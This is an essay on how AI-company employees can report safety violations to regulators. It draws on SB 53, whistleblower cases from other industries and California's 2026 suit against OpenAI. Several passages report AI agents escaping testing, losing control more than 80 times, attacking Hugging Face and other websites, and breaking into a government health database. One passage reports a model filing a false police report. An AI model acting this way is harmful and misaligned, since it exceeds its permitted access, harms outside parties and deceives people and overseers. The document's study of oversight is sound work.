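The first method requires a way to show employees the company's claims without showing them to the inspector. Baker and colleagues suggest that the company load information, such as its training code, onto a personal computer. An employee would read the parts related to their work while a representative from each side watched the employee but couldn't see the screen. The inspector would be allowed to take away only a digital fingerprint, to confirm that the company made the same claims elsewhere.

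A state regulator could more easily use the second method. An official can ask the engineer, "How many hacking tests did the team run in March, and how long did the model have for each task?" The official can then compare the reply with the company's confidential list without showing it to the engineer. This also makes the engineer less likely to agree with whatever the official seems to believe.

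An insider can be especially useful when a company answers questions by pointing to many documents. In August 2026, Representative Greg Casar led a demand that OpenAI provide information about the Hugging Face attack. According to a follow-up letter from his office, OpenAI responded by pointing to a conference presentation, a blog post, METR and Redwood's investigation, and technical reports. These contain a lot of information, but the reader has to work out which question each one answers. Someone who had worked on the response to the attack could have pointed out, for example, that METR and Redwood's investigators never examined whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate.

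Employees can misremember, hold grudges or misunderstand another team's work, so the regulator shouldn't treat their explanations as final. It can put the same question to the record's custodian under oath. It should also ask only about the suspected violation. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides agree in advance on what inspectors may ask, so that staff could tell their company if inspectors pressed them for trade secrets. The two sides can't make such an agreement if the investigation is secret, but an official can still ask how long a test lasted without asking how the company trained the model.

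### Secure handling by government

An employee can act as an interpreter only if officials have a safe way to ask questions. Before California passed SB 53, Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Whistleblower Protections Comments*, urged the state's expert group on AI to recommend a secure government hotline or office for AI whistleblowers, as well as procedures for receiving, sharing and acting on reports. They thought this might matter even more than protecting whistleblowers from retaliation.

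Without such procedures, Bullock and Arnold expected that nobody would be clearly responsible for a report, and that officials might ignore critical information or use it poorly. They argued that a secure office would also help companies, because their trade secrets would be less likely to reach competitors. Employees would have more assurance that their personal risk would achieve something.

SB 53 doesn't require California's channels to keep reports confidential, so a secure office would still be useful, especially if it had an anonymous inbox like the European AI Office's.

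If someone stole the engineer's letter from a government office, the greatest danger would be to the engineer. The office could reduce that danger by letting only one or two officials see the page explaining how the engineer knows what the letter reports, and giving the investigators the rest.

Baker and colleagues consider a harsher setting, where a government might watch its AI researchers or tamper with their computers. They propose that the company regularly send relevant staff to a building secured by the inspectors, so that a visit wouldn't mark anyone as a whistleblower. All visits would be the same length, because a longer one might suggest the person had something to report. A Californian engineer probably doesn't need these precautions, but should avoid writing to the state from a work laptop.

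### The dismissals at OpenAI

In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute over sensitive information. The dispute concerned their dealings with outside safety groups, including METR, rather than a report to a regulator. It is relevant because one of the three had reportedly removed the sensitive details before sharing, which a careful employee might think was enough.

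According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. When news of the dismissals broke on 1 October, OpenAI said the three dismissed employees had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". It later told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but it didn't say what they were or link the dismissals to METR.

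Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied on 8 October in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that they didn't believe they had ever gone beyond their job mandates in dealing with outsiders. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced models monitorable. They wrote that he had checked with his managers throughout and taken care "to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them", and that Korbak had tried to follow OpenAI's policies on the investigation while the company was still developing them. They also denied leaking information to the press about a new model design that would be harder to monitor.

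OpenAI replied the next day that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as adding that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed the researchers for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

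Neither side has published the materials that Balesni shared, so outsiders can't judge whether he removed enough. The two accounts may not conflict, since he could have removed everything he considered sensitive while OpenAI considered some of the rest sensitive too. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information in OpenAI's investigation concerned the architecture of its infrastructure. An employee who tells a regulator where to find a file faces a smaller version of the same problem, because naming the system that holds the file reveals something about the company's infrastructure.

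The choice of recipient probably matters more in law than the amount of detail. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI as saying that the law protects Californian whistleblowers when they report to the government, to law enforcement or inside their company. Bullock knew of no law that protects disclosures to private safety organisations, and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He withheld judgement on whether OpenAI was right to dismiss the three, since he didn't know what they had shared or with whom. If the engineer sent the same two pages to METR and to the Attorney General, only the disclosure to the Attorney General would clearly be protected.

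Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to Korbak and colleagues, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. They say she then opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. OpenAI hasn't published its own account.

An employee can get into trouble for opening a record, even without copying it. The letter does not need the exact title of the committee's March minutes, so the engineer does not need to look through the committee's folder to find it. "I have not seen the minutes, but the committee's secretary keeps them" gives the Attorney General enough to demand them.

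## What employee reports in other industries supplied

The advice to describe records and leave them in place assumes that a regulator can use a good description to obtain proof. The cases of three employees who reported their companies between 2005 and 2016 partly test this assumption. Dinesh Thakur told American officials that Ranbaxy, an Indian drug maker, was inventing test data. Erika Cheung wrote to laboratory inspectors about the blood-testing company Theranos. Kim Gwang-ho flew from South Korea to Washington with internal documents from the carmaker Hyundai. Regulators acted against all three companies but relied on the employee's own material much more in some cases than in others.

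### Ranbaxy

In August 2004, Thakur's boss at Ranbaxy asked him to find out how reliable the company's test data was. *Dirty medicine* (Eban, 2013) reports that his team found Ranbaxy had fully and accurately tested only eight of 163 products sold in Brazil since 2000. A presentation to directors later that year stated that the company had invented some of the data for more than 200 products in more than 40 countries. Thakur resigned in April 2005.

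In August 2005, he wrote to regulators in several countries under a false name. He posed as a company scientist, used broken English and claimed that Ranbaxy was forcing him to falsify data. Nobody replied. He then wrote to the head of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), saying that the company was selling "untested, spurious, ineffective medication". That phrase is no more precise than his first message, but this time an official replied and asked for a conference call. In October, the official's division requested urgent inspections of three sites. It advised inspectors to collect documents on the day they asked for them, because the informant had said that Ranbaxy forged records overnight.

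FDA inspectors had visited one of the sites, the Paonta Sahib factory, in December 2004 without inside information, and passed it. In February 2006 they knew where to look. They found that staff routinely discarded raw data, under a written procedure that allowed it. The chambers where the company stored drugs to test how fast they broke down were full of stray samples, with no logbooks to identify them. The inspectors also took samples of an acne drug, which turned out to degrade long before its expiry date.

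These two visits are the closest the three cases come to an experiment, because the agency inspected the same factory with and without an employee's help. But there may have been more to find on the second visit, because around the start of 2005 Ranbaxy decided to move production of its US drugs to Paonta Sahib from a more troubled factory.

Thakur probably gave the FDA more than a description. In 2005 he complained that it had approved a Ranbaxy drug despite "all the data you have in your possession today". Eban doesn't list what he had sent. It was enough to justify an inspection but not to reverse the approval, which the official told him would take actual proof of fraud.

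For some of the worst allegations, the key record didn't exist, so no employee could have copied it. The head of drug-stability testing at another factory wrote in an email about 22 products that needed updated paperwork, "Data is not available for any of the products." An employee can report that a company never ran a test, and the regulator can check by demanding the raw data. A copy of that email would also have been evidence of what the top of the company knew, because its author had sent it to the chief executive too.

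The government collected most of its proof itself. Investigators searched Ranbaxy's US headquarters in February 2007 and took the computers, and the FDA tested close to 100 drug samples. The government also wanted audits of Paonta Sahib by Parexel, a consultancy that Ranbaxy had hired. It subpoenaed them in 2007, according to BioCentury's *Ranbaxy pharmaceuticals news*, but Ranbaxy claimed they were legally privileged. Scrip reported the Justice Department's complaint that the company had released some audit documents but held back those the FDA most wanted. The government filed a motion in court in July 2008, and PharmAsia News' *Two Months On, U.S. DOJ Withdraws Motion Against Ranbaxy* (2008) reported that the government dropped it once it was satisfied with what it had received.

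An employee who gave the government a copy of the audits might have saved it a year. Officials might also have faced a new dispute over whether they could read the copy, as in the Mitsubishi case. Thakur had left before Parexel began the audits, so he never had to decide whether to give officials a copy.

Ranbaxy pleaded guilty in May 2013 and agreed to pay $500 million. It admitted, among other things, that it had given the FDA false dates for stability tests, as Gaffney (2013) reported in *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty to Felony Charges in Largest False Claims Case Ever*. A regulator proves that a date is false by comparing the company's submission with its laboratory records. Thakur told the FDA that this comparison was worth making, and he received more than $48 million for doing so.

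### Theranos

Theranos ran blood tests for the public at a laboratory in Newark, California. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that inspects such laboratories, finished the on-site part of its inspection there on 20 November 2015, after Cheung's message. In January 2016, the agency found that the laboratory had broken several standards. KFF Health News' *CMS* (2016) summarised the most serious finding, that the laboratory's practices put patients in "immediate jeopardy".

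The message was not the only reason for the visit. In its letter to the company, CMS called the inspection a "recertification and complaint survey", so it combined a routine check with a response to a complaint. Inspectors would have come eventually without the complaint. It may have brought them sooner or told them what to look for, but the letter's description of the visit doesn't distinguish between those effects.

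The inspectors could read the laboratory's own quality-control records when they arrived, regardless of what Cheung had sent with her message. Laboratories regularly test samples with known values to check that their machines are accurate. According to *Theranos May Have Run Blood Tests Despite Problems With Quality* (Groden, 2016), inspectors reported that Theranos had kept testing patients despite erratic results from these checks. Over six months, 81 patients had received blood results without adequate quality control. One employee's copy of a few bad results couldn't have supported that count.

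Theranos replied that the inspectors had made no findings on several allegations in the press. One was that managers had told staff to keep testing patients despite signs of trouble. Another, from an alleged complaint to CMS, was that a research employee had deleted quality-control data. The lack of a finding doesn't mean either allegation was false. Quality-control records can prove that testing continued after a bad result, but an order to continue might exist only in a message or in someone's memory. Anyone who had received such a message could have quoted it and named the sender.

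### Hyundai

Kim's case best supports the view that regulators need documents. He had worked at Hyundai for 26 years, and in 2015 he joined its Quality Strategy team, which dealt with recalls. That September, Hyundai recalled 470,000 Sonatas in the United States because their engines could stall. It blamed metal debris left over from manufacturing, but Kim thought the engine's design was also at fault and that the problem affected more models.

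In August 2016, he visited the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator. *Blowing the whistle in South Korea* (Jin, 2017) reported that he gave the agency 250 pages of internal documents about the engine and nine other alleged faults. He also cited a report that the Quality Strategy team had written for management. Hyundai denied his allegations.

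American law gives a carmaker five working days to report a safety defect once it knows, or should have known, of one. The case therefore depended on what Hyundai knew and when, much as a case over a late incident report under SB 53 would. NHTSA had raised the stalling problem with Hyundai in June 2015, so it didn't need Kim to tell it that the engines failed, but it lacked an inside view of the company. NHTSA wrote in its *Order Determining Whistleblower Award* that it had been unaware of several critical pieces of information, particularly about Kim's team.

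NHTSA opened investigations of Hyundai and its affiliate Kia in May 2017, nine months after Kim's visit. NHTSA's *Special Order Directed to Hyundai Motor America, Inc* (2017), which had the force of a subpoena, demanded records and sworn answers. For example, Hyundai had to supply the date and notes of every meeting over almost two years at which its Technical Committee had discussed a possible safety defect in the engine.

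The order also had documents attached. For each one in the first set, Hyundai had to state whether it was a company document, which parts (if any) someone else had added, who had created it and when, and whether anyone had shared it with Kia. The order doesn't say where the documents came from, but NHTSA would have had little reason to ask these questions about documents Hyundai had provided. By asking them, NHTSA could turn copies of uncertain origin into evidence that the company had confirmed under oath. Attaching the documents also showed Hyundai what NHTSA had, but this mattered less than usual because Hyundai already knew about Kim.

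Two official accounts of the case give different impressions of how much his material mattered. The award order calls the documents and information he provided the "cornerstone" of the enforcement action. NHTSA's *Consent Order* with Hyundai, the settlement that ended the case in November 2020, bases the agency's assertions on Hyundai's responses and other information from Hyundai, and doesn't credit a whistleblower for them.

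The award order and the settlement differ in emphasis because they had different purposes, and both can be accurate. In the award order, NHTSA had to justify paying Kim the highest share the law allowed, while in the settlement it had to state its case against Hyundai, which still disputed it. Kim's material gave NHTSA a reason to investigate and showed it what to ask, and Hyundai's answers then supplied the formal basis for the penalty.

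A good description might have given NHTSA much of what the documents did. Kim could have named the Quality Strategy team's report, its date and the managers who received it, and the agency could have demanded it. NHTSA also valued Kim's interviews, which explained how the South Korean parent company made decisions for both brands.

Kim's information helped NHTSA disprove Kia's claims about why it hadn't recalled cars earlier. That would have been harder without copies of documents, because the agency might have had only his word against Kia's. Getting the team's report would also have been harder, because it belonged to the parent company in South Korea and the order went to the American subsidiary. NHTSA defined "Hyundai" to include the parent, but an American agency may struggle to enforce a demand for files in Seoul. An employee in California whose company keeps its records there has less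 reason to worry about this.

Hyundai fired Kim in November 2016 for allegedly leaking trade secrets to the media, but reinstated him after a South Korean government body ruled in his favour. Police searched his home and took documents and a hard disk. South Korea's transport ministry ordered Hyundai and Kia to recall 240,000 vehicles over defects he had flagged, as Reuters reported in *Hyundai and Kia Will Recall 240,000 Vehicles After Whistleblower Complaint* (2017). In the United States, the two companies agreed to penalties of $210 million and paid $81 million of that in cash. Kim received $24.3 million in 2021.

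| Case | What the employee supplied | What the regulator obtained | What supported the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranbaxy | An account, answers to questions and apparently some data | Inspections, drug samples, seized computers and the consultants' audits | The company's records and drugs, then its guilty plea |
| Theranos | A message to the inspectors | The laboratory's quality-control records | The inspection |
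| Hyundai | 250 pages, later documents and several interviews | Sworn answers and company records | Hyundai's answers and Kim's documents, in a settlement that Hyundai entered without accepting the allegations |

Regulators gathered their own evidence in every case, including Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. This supports the view that an employee rarely has to prove the violation. The cases give much weaker support to the idea that a description alone is enough, because only Cheung's might be an example, and the inspection in her case was partly routine.

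### Thirty whistleblowers

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, looked at a wider range of cases, drawing 30 at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one by the Government Accountability Project and the other on Wikipedia. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, most commonly intelligence and energy. Beri and Baker spent about two hours on each case, filling in 58 fields from interviews, news reports and academic work.

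At least 90 percent of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported, and roughly four fifths of these insiders were mid-level employees or executives. At least 90 percent also had what Beri and Baker call "complete" knowledge of the wrongdoing. This supports relying on descriptions less strongly than the word "complete" suggests, because a person qualifies by knowing the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing, such as that a company was committing mass fraud. The engineer's angry first draft, which named no model, test or date, could have come from someone with complete knowledge in this sense. The figure shows that whistleblowers usually understood the problem, but not whether they could have named the relevant file.

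The wrongdoing was still going on in 80 percent of cases, which is a more useful finding for a regulator. Where its end date was known, ongoing wrongdoing typically lasted about three years. A company that continues to break a rule produces new records of it, so an official who arrives late may still find fresh evidence. At Ranbaxy, inspectors could look at what was in the stability chambers that week without needing the records from Thakur's time.

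The engineer's case is partly like this. The decision to release the model was a single event, and its main records date from a few days in March. But if the company continues to sell the model without the promised safeguards, its deployment logs will keep showing that they are missing. An employee who reports a continuing breach should say that it is continuing, because the regulator can then look for evidence in newer records if the older ones have gone.

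Beri and Baker's paper doesn't report how many of the 30 handed over documents, or whether those who did were more successful, so it can't settle the main disagreement. The paper acknowledges other limits in its sample. All 30 cases are well known, nearly three quarters are American, and the sample includes only people whose reports eventually had an effect. Even if the sample were fair, finding ongoing wrongdoing in 24 of 30 cases would be consistent with a true share of about 63 to 90 percent.

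Leaving out failures is the most serious of these problems. Suppose that 1,000 employees send bare descriptions and 1,000 send documents, and that regulators act on 20 of the descriptions and 100 of the documents. A list of famous successes would include examples of both, but it would leave out the 980 descriptions that failed. Thakur's first email is a rare failure that people know about, and they know about it only because he tried again.

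### What reporting programmes ask for

Figures from large reporting programmes also include unsuccessful reports. According to figures that Beri and Baker cite, the SEC, the US financial regulator, received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people, or one recipient for roughly every 530 tips.

The SEC pays only when a tip leads to a successful case with penalties above $1 million, so the share of tips that earn awards doesn't measure how many were true. An accurate tip can concern something too small to pursue. Cases can also take years, so many of the 47 recipients had probably submitted their tips well before 2024. The figures don't separate tips with documents from tips without them.

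Even if a programme published both rates, they would not show how much the documents themselves helped. Employees who can copy a document are often closer to the events than those who can't, and would probably send better descriptions too. If the SEC confirmed 10 percent of tips with attachments and 2 percent of the rest, some of the gap would come from differences between the people reporting. A fairer comparison would use equally specific reports that differed only in whether a copy was attached. A new AI office could collect this information from its first day by noting whether each report named a record, whether it included a copy, and whether the company later produced the record.

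The SEC may have little time for each report. Critics cited by Beri and Baker estimate that 30 to 50 people sort its tips. It receives about 25,000 tips a year, so each person would have to handle at least 500. A reader with that workload may not get past the first page, so the engineer should put the broken promise, the score and the release date at the top of it.

The *Whistleblower Program* page of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) doesn't require a particular form or supporting documents, although it offers help with large attachments. It asks people to leave out legally privileged material. An agency lawyer reviews each report and sends it to investigators, who may follow up with questions. Awards could still encourage people to submit more than the agency requires, because it considers how significant their information was and how much they helped when it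 sets the amount.

### What carries over to AI

The inspectors at Theranos and Ranbaxy had established standards to apply. Eban visited a testing laboratory in New Jersey where staff wrote results in black ink, checked them in red, banned correction fluid and never threw data away. In an industry with rules like these, a missing logbook is itself a breach, so an inspector doesn't have to work out what it would have shown.

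An AI regulator often can't treat missing records as a violation in themselves. Suppose officials visit the engineer's company and learn that it deletes the transcripts of its hacking tests after a week. SB 53 has no general rule against this, so they would still have to find a promise in the company's safety framework that the deletion broke. The European duty to keep technical documentation is closer to the drug rules, but it is much newer, and nobody has settled how detailed the records must be. A report of missing data is therefore less useful in AI than it was at Ranbaxy, unless the employee can also name the promise that required the company to keep the data.

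Officials' experience matters as much as rules. A drug inspector can see the problem at once in a stability chamber full of unlabelled samples, but an official who opens a folder of transcripts may not know whether half of them are missing. Even specialist investigators from METR and Redwood needed three visits to OpenAI to find out how much of the record they had. An AI company's employee therefore has to do more of the explaining that Kim did for NHTSA. This favours a longer description and a way for officials to ask questions, rather than more files.

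The FDA also had leverage that California lacks. A drug company needs the agency's approval to sell a new product, so the FDA could penalize Ranbaxy for withholding evidence. A court later found that Ranbaxy had lost an application for an antibiotic because it wouldn't submit the Parexel audits, as Outsourcing-Pharma reported in *Parexel audit reports come under scrutiny thanks to Ranbaxy’s FDA lawsuit* (2015). In 2009, the FDA went further and made the company prove that its data from Paonta Sahib was genuine before approving drugs from there. An AI developer doesn't need California's permission to release a model. If it holds back a results page, the Attorney General has to go to court, and the model can stay on sale in the meantime.

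The older cases were also slow. The FDA first restricted imports of 30 Ranbaxy drugs in September 2008, three years after Thakur wrote to it, and it had approved 11 of them in those three years. Kim waited more than four years for the settlement with Hyundai. A generic drug or a car engine changes little over such a period, so a regulator can keep collecting samples and complaints. An AI company may replace a model within months and keep only some of the records. A regulator that took as long as the FDA did with Ranbaxy could win its case years after people stopped using the model.

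## When the company refuses, delays or loses the records

An employee's description of a record can replace a copy only if the company then hands over the record. Suppose the Attorney General demands the results page for run C-118. The company's lawyers ask for six more weeks, then another month. They send the published safety framework, a blog post and the results of a later run instead. When pressed, they say that the evaluation team overwrote the March page on 20 April, as it routinely does, and that the committee approved the release by telephone and kept no minutes.

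Those answers could all be honest, and the state would still have a precise letter with nothing to check it against. A screenshot, which the engineer could have taken in a second, would have given the state something to compare with the letter.

The risk that a company will withhold or lose records is the best argument for employees to bring material with their report. Otherwise, the state can only guess what the company has left out of its answer. If an employee has already supplied a copy, the company can't be sure what the state holds, so giving a partial answer is much riskier. A pointer to the records has some of the same effect, but if the company denies that a run took place, officials have only the employee's word for it.

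### California's investigation of OpenAI

California's investigation of OpenAI is a recent test of this argument.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents attacked Hugging Face |
| September | Attorney General Rob Bonta announces a formal investigation of the attack |
| 30 September | The state serves an investigative subpoena on OpenAI, and announces it the next day |
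| 16 November | The state sues OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court |
| 22 November | Bonta repeats the main claims in a newsletter |

The investigation followed an incident that both companies had made public, and is not known to have begun with an employee's report. When the state announced the subpoena, Bonta had not yet accused OpenAI of breaking the law. In *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, Duball quotes him saying that developers who fail to prevent cyberattacks can be held accountable, and that his office was "committed to determining if that is the case here." He sued 47 days after the state served the subpoena.

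The California Attorney General's complaint says OpenAI had answered the state's subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications that gave high-level descriptions of selected incidents. If this account is right, the state had obtained no internal tickets, logs or transcripts by the time of the complaint. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) quotes a further allegation that OpenAI "failed to substantially comply" with the September subpoena.

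According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state contrasts this with the 27 incidents that OpenAI had disclosed publicly.

These totals are hard to interpret without the records behind them. Duball reports that OpenAI had sent notices to 100 outside organisations by 30 September, but one incident can affect several organisations, and some incidents may have affected nobody outside the company. The 80 incidents could include both a serious attack and an agent that opened a web page it shouldn't have. The state says OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about "the full universe of incidents", which it would need to tell the serious incidents from the minor ones.

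OpenAI disputes that it is uncooperative. Boone reported that its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press it had engaged "constructively" with the Attorney General's office to share information and would continue to do so. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a longer version of the statement, which lists the technical report OpenAI published, the independent report it commissioned, and its notices to affected organisations. Pusateri also argued that the suit singled out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The statement doesn't identify any internal records that OpenAI gave the state.

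The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) covered Bonta's newsletter, which contained no new evidence. No court ruling on the claims was public by early December.

### Two readings of the case

The case strongly supports the view that employees should bring material with their reports. The state had compulsory power, a famous incident and a cooperative victim, but after nearly seven weeks it still had no internal records. An employee with the on-call team's note from 27 June could have given the state more in one page than the subpoena had produced. The delay also mattered for safety. Headwaters Wire reports that OpenAI resumed training its most capable models on 1 October, the day after the state served its subpoena, so the work continued while officials waited.

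The case can also be read the opposite way, because the state sued anyway. It had OpenAI's admission and technical report, and the findings of METR and Redwood's investigators, so it could describe the attack in detail without anyone smuggling out a log. Nearly seven weeks is also a short time for a large company to search its records. The US government waited about a year for Ranbaxy's audits before going to court. How much of the delay was unreasonable depends on what California asked for and when OpenAI had promised to deliver it, and so far only the state has described OpenAI's response in detail.

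The state says it lacked a full account of OpenAI's safety incidents. The company reported a total of more than 80, so it probably has a list. If an employee had given the state the list's title and the name of the team that maintains it, the state could have demanded that one document. A judge can tell whether a company has produced a named list much more easily than whether it has "substantially" complied with a request for everything about its safety incidents. Subpoenas can still fail when a regulator most needs them, but that doesn't mean OpenAI's staff should have copied the logs.

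### The gap between suing and proving

The state introduces its allegations with the words "based on information and belief". In California, this means that the party suing has some basis for believing its claims but doesn't know first-hand that they are true. Section 128.7 of California's Code of Civil Procedure lets a lawyer sign a complaint if each factual claim either has evidence behind it or is likely to have it after further investigation and is identified as such. If OpenAI asks the judge to dismiss the case at the start, the judge will assume that the alleged facts are true and decide only whether they would amount to a violation of the law.

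At trial, the state will have to prove those facts. Its main allegations differ in how far the public evidence already goes.

| Allegation | Evidence available when the state sued | Records that could prove it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times | Its admission to the state | The list of incidents, with tickets and logs for each |
| It ignored or missed signs before the attack | Its technical report, which describes the alert of 27 June | The ticket for that alert, and messages about it |
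| It did not follow its own monitoring policies | Its published framework, and later disclosures of gaps | Monitoring settings and alerts from the test runs |
| It misled the public about its safeguards | Its public statements | Dated records of which safeguards were active |

Internal records matter when accounts of an incident differ. The state writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI says its own staff found the stolen credentials on 20 July and then contacted Hugging Face. The two accounts may describe different moments, since Hugging Face had already announced the break-in. OpenAI's internal tickets and messages from that week should show who at the company realised what, and when.

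The state has less to prove under the law it chose. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) says the suit accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigations, but the legal claims are unfair competition and public nuisance. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a statement can be fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if nobody intended to deceive. A false-statement case under SB 53 would have to overcome the good-faith exception, so it would depend more on private emails.

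The financial penalties are smaller too. The state seeks $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. A court could count differently, for example by the number of people deceived. The orders the state wants, which include making OpenAI surrender profits and change how it works, probably matter much more to the company.

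Suing gives the state a second way to get the records. Each side in a California lawsuit can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. The plaintiff can normally send its first demand for documents ten days after serving the defendant, who then has 30 days to respond. Even if the state served OpenAI on the day it filed, the first response wouldn't be due until the end of December. So it is too early to know whether the state will get the internal records or whether it can do without them.

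### A lawsuit without any subpoena power

Four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in the same court that November. Before suing, they had no power to compel anything. In its opening pages, Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* relies on news reports and the companies' own statements. It cites press coverage of an AI agent that gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database, and of an Anthropic model that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. It also quotes a stock-market filing in which Anthropic warned that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

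The nonprofits could therefore start the same general kind of case as the state, under the same law, without confidential records. This weakens the second reading of California's investigation. If anyone can file such a complaint using newspaper articles, we can infer little from Bonta's filing about whether he had enough evidence to win.

Public evidence is more useful to the nonprofits' argument than to the state's. The nonprofits contend that the companies are building systems that nobody can reliably control, and executives have said similar things in interviews. Bonta's case depends more on what OpenAI did in particular weeks. But a private party, unlike the state, can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if it lost money or property because of the unfair practice, so the nonprofits' suit might fail without anyone examining any logs.

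### The Cruise video

OpenAI's dispute with California is over whether the company gave too little information. A regulator can also receive part of a record without realising that anything is missing, as happened with Cruise, a driverless-taxi company owned by General Motors.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise staff met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. According to the DMV, the video they showed ended at the first stop, and nobody mentioned that the car had moved again. The DMV found out from another government agency, asked for the rest of the video and received it on 13 October. Eleven days later it suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver.

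Cruise insisted that it had shown the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that staff had meant to play all of it but that internet problems probably kept officials from seeing it clearly. The firm also found that staff had chosen to let the video "speak for itself" instead of telling officials about the dragging. More than 100 employees, including senior leaders, knew about the dragging before the meeting.

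Any of those employees could have corrected the DMV with one sentence telling it to ask for the footage after the first stop. None of them needed to copy the video, because Cruise still had it and handed over the rest when the DMV asked. The case supports pointers more clearly than California's investigation does, because the company had answered too narrowly and a short pointer would have fixed that.

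Unlike an AI regulator, though, the DMV could take Cruise's cars off the road without first going to court, so Cruise had a strong reason to produce the video quickly. The DMV also benefited because another agency had the missing fact. The same could happen with OpenAI, which has had to answer several authorities. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena to the company on 24 August, five weeks before California served its own. If OpenAI gave Alabama a record that it withheld from California, officials who could compare the two responses would notice.

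### Remedies that don't require taking files

Regulators have several ways to deal with a company that stalls or loses records, and each works against some failures better than others.

| Remedy | Failure it can cure | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Preservation demand | Routine deletion after the demand arrives | Records already gone; deliberate deletion |
| Court enforcement | Refusal and delay | Months of argument; records that nobody has named |
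| Obstruction penalties | Some deliberate deletion and false answers | Honest losses; cases where nobody can prove intent |
| Sworn interviews | Decisions that nobody wrote down | Poor memories; witnesses who won't talk |
| Record-keeping duties | Records that a company never made or kept too briefly | Companies that ignore the duty; gaps from before it began |

A preservation demand is usually the first step because an official can send one the day a report arrives, before deciding whether to investigate further. It also makes later deletion much harder to excuse. A California appeal court held in *Victor Valley Union High School District v. Superior Court* (2023) that a party must keep electronic evidence once it has notice that a lawsuit is probable. A company that overwrites a page can plausibly say it expected no lawsuit, unless it had already received a letter telling it to save that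 page.

A demand can also cover records the company no longer has. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) orders OpenAI to describe every such relevant document, with its author, recipients, date, title and contents. If someone destroyed the document, OpenAI must state who did it, when, how and why. Officials could compare OpenAI's descriptions with an employee's, and any document that only the employee described would need explaining.

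Alabama also defined the incident partly by OpenAI's blog post as it stood on 6 August and Hugging Face's report as it stood on 19 August, so OpenAI can't narrow the request by editing its post. Using dated versions this way would be useful elsewhere. The subpoena asks for every earlier version of each document too, which would expose a quietly revised results page if the old version still existed.

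If a company refuses to hand over records, the state can ask a court to enforce its demand, but this takes time, and the court order can't cover more than the state demanded. If the state never learned that the hacking test ran twice, a judge may enforce its request for "the March result" and the company may comply in full by producing only the lower score.

Penalties for obstruction are meant to make hiding a record riskier than producing it. California's Penal Code section 135 makes it a misdemeanour to destroy or conceal something knowing that it is about to be evidence in a lawful investigation. The usual maximum for a misdemeanour is six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. The fine is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but the jail term might deter an employee whose manager tells them to delete a record. Federal law allows up to 20 years in prison for destroying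 or falsifying records to obstruct a federal matter, but it doesn't cover an investigation that belongs only to a state.

In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for submitting incomplete crash reports to the federal road-safety regulator, and later a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation. Both penalties came long after the DMV had the video. Such penalties may discourage other companies from doing the same, but they don't recover deleted records.

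In a California civil case, a jury may also hold a company's wilful suppression of evidence against it. This helps the state most when it can show that the record existed and roughly what it contained. A good letter from an employee, written before the deletion, can point officials to proof of both. For example, the page's title may survive in an index, and colleagues who read the page can testify about the score.

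The regulator can use sworn interviews when there was never a document. If the Release Committee approved a model by telephone, its members can still answer questions about the call. But witnesses can refuse to incriminate themselves, and they may forget or prepare their answers with the company's lawyers. Interviewing them separately helps, because six committee members who invented a call would have trouble giving matching details.

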